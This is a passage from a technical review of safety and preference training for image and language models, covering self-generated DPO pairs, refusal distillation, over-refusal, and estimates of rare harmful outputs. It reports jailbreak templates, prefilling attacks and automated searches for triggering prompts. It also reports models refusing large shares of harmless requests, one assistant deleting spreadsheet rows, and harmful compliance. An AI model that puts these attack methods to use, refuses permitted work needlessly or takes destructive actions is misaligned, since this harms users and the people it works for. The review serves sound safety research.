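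They attribute this to a shared cause. The original model tended to ignore words such as "left of", but on other prompts it got the arrangement right by chance often enough for training to reinforce the right behavior, and the improvement carried over. Failures with their own causes often remained. For example, both the original and the trained model drew "a purple bear" as a purple toy. A version trained without the KL penalty learned to draw the bear, so the penalty can also preserve a failure by keeping the policy near the reference model.

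A rare harm might likewise disappear if it shares a cause with common failures and persist if it doesn't. But Zhang and Liu studied missing successes, and these were not very rare. When they drew 128 images for each of the 31 prompts, the original model placed both objects correctly in 56 of the 3,968 images, about one in 70.

Unsafe images are scarce in the usual preference data. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, blocked a list of phrases and filtered the prompts again afterward, but acknowledge that some of these images remain. The labels record which image a user liked, and a user who asked for an unsafe image may well have preferred it. SafetyDPO, a 2024 method later renamed AlignGuard, instead trains the model on a synthetic dataset of harmful and safe images. This provides plenty of examples to reject, but it doesn't show how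 often the model would produce harmful images from ordinary prompts.

None of the measurements above counts unsafe images before and after training. ImageReward comes closest because its score reflects harmlessness as well as quality, but an average score is as insensitive to rare harms as the language benchmarks are. Zhu and colleagues directly counted distorted videos, but distortion was a common failure, affecting between 4.5% and 21% of their videos.

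## Safety training with the model's own responses

In safety training, the model should learn to refuse some requests and answer the rest. Researchers can check whether it refuses by sending it harmful requests and counting how often it complies, which is a more specific measure than an average win rate.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared preference pairs from different sources. They first fine-tuned six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Then they ran DPO with 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, building the pairs in seven ways.

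The test used the first 100 entries in AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rate for each kind of pair, averaged over the six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Basis for the label | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
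| Dataset's preferred response | Model's own | Source | 56.5% | 31–69% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | Source | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | Source | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | Reward model | 28.3% | 3–45% |
| Dataset's preferred response | Dataset's other response | People | 25.7% | 4–41% |
| Best from 11 models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the same 11 | Reward model | 22.2% | 4–39% |
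| Model's own best | Model's own worst | Reward model | 14.3% | 1–29% |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models. For Llama-3.1-8B the rate was 16%, compared with 56% when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and 50% when a larger model did. The pattern was similar with 10,000 prompts from another safety dataset.

Wang and colleagues emphasize how badly stronger models' responses worked as the chosen responses. But the outside model's strength does not seem to be the problem, because SafeRLHF's preferred responses did just as badly, and they came from Alpaca models, which are much weaker than GPT-4o. Pairing SafeRLHF's preferred responses with the trained model's own attempts instead of the dataset's rejected responses raised the attack success rate from 25.7% to 56.5%, so self-generated negatives made the result worse when the chosen response came from another model.

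### Learning who wrote the response

If the model's own response is always the rejected one, the policy can lower the DPO loss by moving away from its own style, whether or not it becomes safer. Wang and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that this happened when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, while with self-generated pairs it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. They also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped in the self-generated pairs.

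Neither result is conclusive alone, because a simple classifier might also separate refusals from harmful answers, which is the difference training is supposed to teach. The attack results strengthen the evidence. The policy had learned to rank the preferred response higher in almost all of its training pairs, but it still complied with about half of the harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues could not find the feature that revealed which response in a pair was preferred. In one run that paired the dataset's preferred responses with the model's own, the attack success rate was 51%. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the two sets of responses, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier could separate the two sets moderately well. Pairs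 that were very hard to separate worked less well, perhaps because the two responses hardly differed in safety.

Incorrect labels could also explain the results. In the three worst arrangements, nobody checked whether the chosen response was safer than the rejected one. The models had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so some of their own responses were probably refusals, and marking those as rejected would teach a model to refuse less. In the four better arrangements, a reward model or a person ranked the responses. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which a reward model ranks the responses in the GPT-4o pairs, which would help separate the two explanations, but they leave it out of their full results. Those results also omit the attack success rate before DPO, so the mixed pairs may have made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

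The advantage over pairs that a reward model picked from several models' responses is much less certain. With 100 requests per model, self-generated pairs beat the better of the two pools by more than two standard errors only for Llama-2-7B, where the attack success rates were 10% and 25%. The ranking also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report a second rate that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. By that measure, the pool of responses from 11 models did better than self-generated pairs for five models and tied with them for the sixth. This measure is crude, since a model can refuse in other words. After training on its own responses, Mistral-7B v0.3 had a rate of 68% by refusal phrases and 3% by GPT-4o's ratings. However, the GPT-4o rate counts a response rated 4 as safe.

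Wang and colleagues consider the effect specific to safety because the source of the pairs hardly changed the models' scores on five general benchmarks. But these are all multiple-choice tests, which measure little about how a model writes. The source often made a large difference on ordinary requests in the AlpacaEval comparisons, where models write full answers.

### Pairs made of two refusals

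Self-generated pairs can also make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal in two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained on about 370 (85%) of 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a small reward model chose between responses with the same label.

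One round of DPO reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. Training on these pairs made the chosen refusals less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement, and much of the lost probability went to harmful answers.

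Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs, about 18, whose two responses were least alike in the model's internal representations. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also raised them, but when more pairs were kept, the rates fell again. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen response also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal less than filtering did. The chosen refusals still became less likely in the filtered runs, so some of their probability must have gone to other refusals.

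Pairs from other models did not weaken refusal, but this doesn't show that other models are a better source. Each of those pairs contained a refusal and a harmful answer, so they differed from the self-generated pairs in contrast as well as source. Razin and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high for the self-generated pairs. The filtered runs used the same high rate and still improved refusal, which suggests that contrast was the more important factor.

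Contrast may also explain why Wang and colleagues got the opposite result with self-generated pairs. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses, which should produce larger differences than pairing two random samples. They also used far more prompts and a tenth of the learning rate.

Pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer become harder to find as a model becomes safer. If a model complies with each harmful request once in 1,000 attempts, two samples will include one of each about 0.2% of the time, so 10,000 prompts would yield only about 20 such pairs.

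### Refusals that the model writes under instruction

Several methods from 2026 avoid this problem by training on the model's own refusals with supervised or distillation losses instead of preference pairs. They therefore provide evidence about where safety responses should come from, but not directly about DPO.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, worked with reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Training for reasoning can weaken a model's refusals, and safety training can in turn weaken its reasoning. Their method, from January, has four steps:

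1. For each request labeled harmful, they add an instruction that tells the model the request is harmful and should be refused. The model then writes its reasoning and a refusal.
2. For each harmless request, the model answers without any added instruction.
3. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, discards responses that it considers unsafe.
4. They fine-tune the model to produce the remaining responses to the original requests, without the added instruction.

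On Qwen3-4B, this reduced the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 38.2% to 9.6%. Needless refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose from 0.8% to 2.8%. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the harmful rate fell from 68.4% to 40.4%, and accuracy fell by one point.

Lee and colleagues also compared their method with published ones that use a larger model's responses, but those methods also differ in their data and training. A better test of how the source matters is an experiment in which two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, trained on each other's refusals. Qwen's reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points when it trained on DeepSeek's refusals, compared with half a point when it trained on its own. But the DeepSeek model's safety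 score, an average of three harmful-response rates and the XSTest refusal rate, improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's refusals and only 8.0 with its own. In this experiment, the main benefit of using a model's own text was preserving its reasoning, and that text was not always the best source for safety.

The model's own refusals are much more predictable to it than text from a larger model. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on refusals it had written, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 65%. On a dataset written by a larger model, its perplexity was 7.35, or a typical probability of 14%. Fine-tuning on the more predictable text should change the model less.

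Sampling without the added instruction worked poorly. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. Training on this data slightly worsened the safety score, from 19.6% to 21.3% (lower is better), while the full method improved it to 4.5%. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time has a 3% chance of passing this filter, so the data consisted mostly of prompts that the model already handled well. Keeping any safe response from the five would have been a fairer test.

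One weakness is that Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and measured harmfulness. If the classifier misses some kind of harm, that harm can remain in the training responses and go uncounted in the results.

### Training on the model's current attempts

ThinkSafe's responses come from a frozen copy of the starting model, so they become stale as training proceeds. In May 2026, Fu, Yu and colleagues proposed using the current model's own responses instead, in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The model answers a request without any special instruction. A frozen copy of the starting model, given a safety instruction, then computes next-token probabilities at each position in that answer. Training brings the model's probabilities closer to the copy's.

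Suppose the instructed copy gives a 90% probability to a first token that opens a refusal and 10% to one that opens a compliant answer, while the model gives them 10% and 90%. The KL divergence at that token is about 1.76. Tokens on which the two agree contribute almost nothing to the update, whereas ordinary supervised training gives every token of a refusal equal weight. On 500 harmful requests, Fu and colleagues found that the divergence was greatest in the first 10 tokens and had faded after about 30.

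Fu and colleagues wrote 30 versions of the instruction and measured how often each one turned an unsafe response into a safe one. In tests of three versions on three models, the versions that did this more often also produced safer models after training. For harmless requests, the copy gets a different instruction that encourages it to help. *EOPSA* (2026), a later method of the same kind, also tells the copy not to add safety disclaimers to harmless answers.

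The table averages results over the five reasoning models that Fu and colleagues trained. They ran all three methods themselves on prompts from SafeChain, a public safety dataset whose original responses come from a larger model. The harmful rate is an average over three benchmarks.

| Training | Harmful responses | Needless refusals, XSTest | Needless refusals, WildJailbreak | Reasoning accuracy |
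|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| Larger model's responses | 41.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 2.0% | 17.7% | 64.8% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 12.5% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 67.9% |

Both methods that use the model's own responses reduced harmful compliance far more than training on the larger model's responses did, but they increased needless refusal. On-policy training balanced the two better on average, though not for every model. Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts after on-policy training, compared with 7.6% after ThinkSafe.

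Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement over ThinkSafe to learning from fresh attempts, but their method also used a carefully selected safety instruction and an extra instruction for harmless requests. Lee and colleagues had compared ThinkSafe on Qwen3-0.6B with on-policy self-distillation that used ThinkSafe's own plain instruction. The safety scores were nearly the same, at 29.7% for ThinkSafe and 28.9% for the on-policy method. On-policy training gave 1.7 points higher reasoning accuracy but took 37 hours, compared with about 3 for ThinkSafe. GRPO, with the safety classifier as part of its reward, took 21 hours and reached a safety score of only 37.0%. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that the choice of instruction accounts for much of the safety gain that Fu and colleagues found.

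### Safety training for models that read images

Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe in Its Own Words* that warning a model that a request is harmful can fail when the request includes an image. In LLaVA-CoT, a reasoning model that takes images as input, the warning reduced attack success from 55.6% to zero when the harmful request was in text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when it appeared inside an image. Better reasoning did not always lead to a safe answer, and the model could also give a safe answer after unsafe reasoning.

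Their November method therefore guides the reasoning and the answer separately. The model drafts its reasoning, revises it under one instruction, and then writes an answer under another. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the results. For harmless requests, the model responds without guidance.

They compared this method with an existing one in which a stronger outside model wrote the responses. Both methods used the same 4,055 training inputs and training settings. The table shows average results over two tests for attacks and two for needless refusal.

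| Model and training | Attack success | Needless refusal | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT, no safety training | 58.1% | 30.7% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-CoT, outside model's responses | 2.8% | 71.7% | 61.1% |
| LLaVA-CoT, own guided responses | 1.7% | 55.9% | 62.2% |
| R1-OneVision, no safety training | 60.3% | 33.4% | 63.1% |
| R1-OneVision, outside model's responses | 1.3% | 69.5% | 58.2% |
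| R1-OneVision, own guided responses | 2.6% | 58.7% | 62.6% |

Training on the model's own responses reduced needless refusals by 11 to 16 points compared with training on the outside model's, with similar protection against attacks. But the trained models still refused more than half of the harmless test requests. General accuracy scores barely changed for LLaVA-CoT, so they would not have shown this problem. On two broader safety benchmarks, the guided responses led to slightly more harmful answers than the outside model's did.

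The guidance was essential. When LLaVA-CoT trained on its own responses without guidance, attack success fell only to 51.4%. A simple warning lowered it to 40.5%, guiding the reasoning lowered it to 29.9%, and guiding both the reasoning and the final answer lowered it to 1.7%.

### The cost of needless refusal

A model can score perfectly on a set of harmful requests by refusing everything, so a developer also needs to know how often it refuses harmless ones. Wang and colleagues and Razin and colleagues did not measure this. Lee and colleagues found that such refusals can be common. After training on stock refusals with a fixed line of reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 11.8% of the requests in StrongReject, another safety benchmark, compared with 33.9% after ThinkSafe. But it also refused 83.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

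López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety for Whom?* that the model's own refusals can have the same effect. They applied a version of ThinkSafe to a narrower policy, under which Qwen3-8B should refuse to write manipulative political material but still answer factual questions about politics. After one attempt per prompt, 19.9% of the harmful prompts had no acceptable refusal. ThinkSafe would drop these prompts, although they may be the ones where the model most needs training. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the share of such prompts to 0.2%.

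Training on this more complete set of refusals, with no harmless examples, reduced unsafe responses from 26.3% to 0.14% on three broad safety benchmarks, but needless refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Training for up to 12 passes, compared with ThinkSafe's three, may have contributed.

Adding harmless requests with helpful answers reduced the problem. In a separate comparison, XSTest refusals were 15.2% when another model had written the helpful answers and 5.2% when Qwen3-8B had written them, though compliance with harmful requests was somewhat higher. López-Ávila and colleagues also created pairs of closely matched prompts on the same political topic, one harmful and one harmless. Adding these pairs to training reduced refusals of harmless prompts in a separate set from 32.9% to 4.2%, but refusals of the harmful ones also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

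### Known harmful requests and rare failures

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which test requests were harmful and usually drew one response to each. Such tests can reveal common failures but not rare ones. ThinkSafe's rate of 0.32% on StrongReject for Qwen3-8B is one harmful response in 313. Even if a model passed all 100 AdvBench requests that Wang and colleagues used, its true failure rate on similar requests could be as high as about 3%.

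The results differ when an attacker can try repeatedly. Fu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 159 harmful tasks, combining each with many jailbreak templates, which are prompts people have written to get around refusals. After on-policy self-distillation, only 0.7% of attempts succeeded, but at least one template worked on 61.6% of the tasks. After ThinkSafe, the figures were 1.4% and 90.6%. On-policy training was more reliable against attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer, reducing their success to zero on two of the five models. But when another model kept rewriting the request based on earlier failures, on-policy training did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five.

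The training methods have a similar blind spot, because a developer must label a request as harmful before asking the model to write a refusal. If a model only rarely responds dangerously to an ordinary request, the developer would label the request harmless and let the model answer normally. If the dangerous response appeared in the samples, ThinkSafe's classifier could remove it from the data, but supervised training on the remaining answers would not directly make that response less likely.

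## Measurements of how often harmful outputs occur

A developer who samples eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts has 80,000 responses to build preference pairs from. If each response has probability p of being a certain kind of failure, the expected number of failures is 80,000 × p, and the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^80,000.

| Probability per response | Expected failures in 80,000 responses | Chance of seeing none | Expected failures in a billion uses |
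|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 0.03% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 45% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.008 | 99% | 100 |

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that rate, users send a billion messages in less than ten hours.

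A sample without failures is weak evidence of safety. If none of the 80,000 responses fails, the true probability of failure could still be as high as 1 in 27,000 (at 95% confidence), or about 37,000 failures in a billion uses. The developer would need about three million responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once.

Eight failures also provide little training data. They would almost certainly come from eight different prompts, so at most eight of the 10,000 pairs would include one. If a reward model picks the best and worst response to each prompt, a failure becomes the rejected response only when the reward model ranks it last.

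### Prompts with unequal risk

The table assumes that every prompt carries the same risk. Suppose instead that one prompt in a million always produces the failure and the rest never do. The average failure rate is still one in a million, but a set of 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous one. If it does contain one, all eight responses to that prompt fail, and there is no safe response to prefer. Spreading the same 80,000 responses over 80,000 prompts would raise the chance of seeing the failure to about 8%, but a self-generated pair needs two responses to the same prompt.

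Real prompts fall between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed data from repeated attempts to get harmful answers to 159 HarmBench requests from Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. For most of the models, however, the average of this chance across requests fell much more slowly, because some requests had values of p very close to zero.

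They proved that if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of requests that have not produced a harmful answer after k attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). With b = 0.5, for example, each halving of that share takes four times as many attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request produced a harmful answer within the sampling budget, so there were no very resistant requests to slow the decline.

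A finite sample cannot show how resistant a request is if none of the attempts produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 such attempts, the probability p of a harmful answer per attempt could be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the whole distribution of p, so that its area below the detection limit matches the share of requests with no harmful answers. The result depends on the curve having the right shape below that limit, where there are no measurements.

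### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test with one answer per request can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongReject, without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request once by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and then 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. A model fine-tuned to judge harmfulness scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

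| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore not the share of its answers that were harmful. The two tests also differ in decoding, since one uses greedy decoding and the other uses random sampling. A model that gives a harmful answer in 20% of random samples may still refuse under greedy decoding, so part of the increase would probably appear with only a few random samples.

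Judge errors also accumulate over so many answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers 63% of the time. The Olmo result limits how much this can explain, because even if every harmful verdict on Olmo were an error, and errors were equally likely on every request, the error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. That rate could not produce Llama's 74%, although the judge might make more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

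A smaller experiment shows how much the judge can matter. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Llama 2-7B to each of 50 harmful requests, again without a jailbreak. In their earlier test with one answer per request, none of three automatic judges had found a harmful answer. With 100 answers, a search for missing refusal phrases counted 100% of the requests as successes, a classifier 80%, and a Qwen3 model with detailed instructions 50%. Some of the answers that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. One of the researchers read the answers and, using informal criteria, estimated the rate at about 42%. Repeated sampling revealed harmful answers that the first test had missed, but at least half of the successes counted by the refusal-phrase search were probably false.

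Llama and Olmo differ in almost every part of their training, so the gap between them is not evidence about preference data. The studies of rare outputs described here show which failures ordinary sampling misses. None of them trains a model to avoid the failures it measures, so they do not show which preference data would make those failures less common.

### Importance sampling

Plain sampling spends nearly all its effort on harmless answers. Importance sampling instead draws answers from a second model, the proposal, which produces the failure more often, and then corrects for the difference. If p(y) is the probability of answer y under the model of interest and q(y) its probability under the proposal, the estimate from k answers is

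(1/k) × the sum of p(y) / q(y) over the harmful answers

Suppose a model gives its only harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the proposal distribution gives that answer with probability 0.2. About 100 of 500 answers sampled from the proposal will be harmful. Each counts as 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure, so the total is about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability of 0.0001. Sampling 500 answers from the model itself would find no failure about 95% of the time.

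Angell and colleagues made their proposals by altering each model's internal activations so that it refused less often, and searched for settings that kept the altered model close to the original. With these proposals, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and it helped most where the behavior was rarest.

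The saving is smaller than in the example because a real model can fail in many different ways, and the proposal may oversample rare failures while missing common ones. Suppose the model has two harmful answers, a common one with a probability of 0.00009 and a rare one with 0.00001, but the proposal gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.199. In 500 draws, the proposal misses the common answer 61% of the time, and the estimate is then about 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. Occasional large overestimates offset this, so the method is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. But a developer who runs it once is more likely than not to conclude that the model is far safer than it is.

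Such estimates are hardest to check for rare failures, where they would be most useful. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of 10,000 plain samples and left out the requests for which those samples contained no failures. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is missing from that many samples 37% of the time.

Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of a proposal. Their method starts many answers, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It then copies answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some in the others. If one of 100 unfinished answers seems likely to fail, the method might replace it with 50 copies, each with a weight of 1/5,000 instead of 1/100. The total weight stays the same, so the extra copies do not bias the estimate.

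In a test on a small story-writing model, the failure had a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the average estimate was 1.67 in 100,000 with the method from Angell and colleagues and 1.25 in 100,000 with the best version of the new method. The new method's apparent advantage is uncertain because the reference value of 1.24 in 100,000 came from about a million plain samples, which contained only about 13 failures. Both methods' estimates also varied from run to run by more than the probability being estimated, so a single run could give the right order of magnitude but could also miss badly.

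### Rare outputs and rare prompts

All these methods measure how often the model fails on a given prompt. A harm can also be rare because few people send the prompt that causes it. Taking more samples per prompt helps find failures that occur rarely on a given prompt, while testing more varied prompts helps find failures caused by rare prompts.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a request gets a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to get around refusals. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4, and from about one in eight million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer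 who sampled a million answers to the original request might see at most one harmful answer, while eight answers to the reworded request would probably include at least one.

Harms can also be common on prompts that look harmless. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find single user messages that trigger unwanted behavior in six open-weight models, and cataloged more than 1,300 patterns. For example, when a user asked for a symbolic way to seal a promise with a friend, Nemotron 3 Ultra gave instructions for a ritual involving serious self-injury. When the researchers resampled responses to the triggering prompts, some behaviors appeared about 1% of the time and others consistently. Even if the training set included a prompt that always triggers an unwanted behavior, eight sampled responses would all be failures.

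The catalog does not show how often users send such prompts. Automated search also tends to exploit mistakes in the judge. An early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the researchers had to revise their criteria repeatedly against human labels.

Developers can search records of real use for unexpected prompts, although the harm may already have happened. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), from OpenAI, describes using reasoning models to examine conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro without making clear what it should delete, and the assistant wrote code that erased entire rows. The article does not report overall failure rates, and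 a search based on users' reactions can miss harms that users do not react to.

Researchers have also tried to estimate the probability that a random prompt triggers a given output when decoding is deterministic, so only the prompt varies. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, did this for very small transformers and probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering prompts often found none and returned an estimate of zero. An existing method that recombined the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability. The choice between them depends on whether a false alarm or a missed failure is worse.

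If a behavior depends on a condition that never occurs in the training prompts, no number of samples from those prompts will reveal it.

### Forecasts from smaller tests

A developer can test thousands of prompts before release, but users will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how likely the worst of those billions would be to produce a harmful behavior. For each test prompt, they measured the probability that the model would produce the behavior, even when it was too low for the behavior to appear in an ordinary sample. They then examined how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

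The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Under this assumption, −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

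Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing the behavior, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁶ probability. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor to each further tenfold increase in prompts gives a forecast of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 3 in 100,000, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, and about 4 in 10,000 for the riskiest of 100,000. The first 1,000 prompts help forecast the risk from later ones even though none of them would be likely to produce the behavior in a few samples.

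Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write up to 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by a very large margin.

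In most of these tests, the behavior was one exact sentence, whose probability the researchers could calculate without sampling. The tests therefore needed little compute, but they did not count other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. They correctly predicted three times out of four whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

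The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users find new applications or attackers adapt to the model. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but a billion uses is a million times as many as 1,000 test prompts.

Importance sampling could estimate the probabilities of full answers that such forecasts need. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups contained versions of the same 309 requests, which makes the task easier than predicting risk for requests on new subjects.

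### Imitations of a rare failure

A developer may know that a failure occurs once in 100,000 responses and still have no example of it to use in a preference pair. To get one, the developer can sample about 100,000 responses, as the bandit lower bounds would suggest, or use a method that needs fewer samples because it makes the model fail more often. If the developer trains on failures produced by such a method, it matters whether they resemble the failures that occur without it.

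In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared such methods against one billion short responses sampled from Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million for each of 20 prompts from real conversations. They labeled every response for seven behaviors that a simple text search can find, such as profanity, switching to Chinese, or mentioning goblins. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behavior, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

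Each method had to build a sampler that produced the behavior at least 10% of the time. The researchers then measured how well the sampler's examples matched the real ones, using the KL divergence in both directions. The divergence is large in one direction if the sampler misses kinds of failure that occur, and large in the other if it produces kinds that rarely occur. The researchers also counted how many responses each method had to generate or evaluate.

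No method both took little effort and closely matched the real behavior. Writing a system prompt that asked for the behavior took little effort, but the match stopped improving after about 100,000 responses. Fine-tuning the model on real examples kept improving the match, but it needed about a million responses to catch up with prompting, mostly because the examples were hard to find. Methods that trained on the sampler's own outputs to save effort did no better overall than this simple fine-tuning, usually because they found too few examples of the rarest behaviors to learn from.

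In one task, the prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means, and about 6 in 100,000 responses contained profanity. Xun and colleagues show a real example in which the model explains the phrase in its usual tone but includes a swear word. A model prompted to imitate this behavior swears at the user and hardly answers the question. Altering the model's activations produced mostly gibberish. The KL divergences between the prompted model and the real failures were about 25 in each direction, compared with 3 to 4 for a model fine-tuned on real examples, which took about 200 times as much compute. A divergence of 25 means that a typical output of the prompted model was tens of billions of times more probable under that model than among the real failures.

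A model told to misbehave produces what it associates with that instruction, while real failures come from attempts to answer the original request. For example, suppose 90% of a model's real failures are helpful explanations with one dangerous detail and 10% are openly malicious. If the model is told to be harmful, the proportions might be 1% and 99%. A developer who collected 1,000 of these imitations would have about ten of the first kind, which matters most, and a judge tested only on imitations might never learn to notice it.

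Prompting and altering activations also gave poor matches with larger models, on four tasks with models of 27 and 31 billion parameters. Every method did worse on two harmful behaviors than on the main tasks, partly because the responses were longer and the divergence accumulated over more tokens. These behaviors had probabilities of about 2 and 9 in 10,000 and required a language model as judge. One of them was encouraging a user toward suicide, which an explicit instruction produced less than 10% of the time in every run.

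KL divergence is a demanding measure, and Xun and colleagues acknowledge that examples that score poorly may still be useful for some purposes. The rejected response in a preference pair does not need to match real failures word for word. It may be enough for it to share the feature that makes them harmful, but the benchmark does not test this.

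## Training on failures the model rarely produces

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests usually does so in its first few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) explains why training on the model's own outputs then teaches it little about how to continue a response that doesn't open with a refusal. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes only the responses the model writes. Once nearly all of them open with a refusal, half-written harmful answers hardly ever appear, so training can rarely penalize how they continue.

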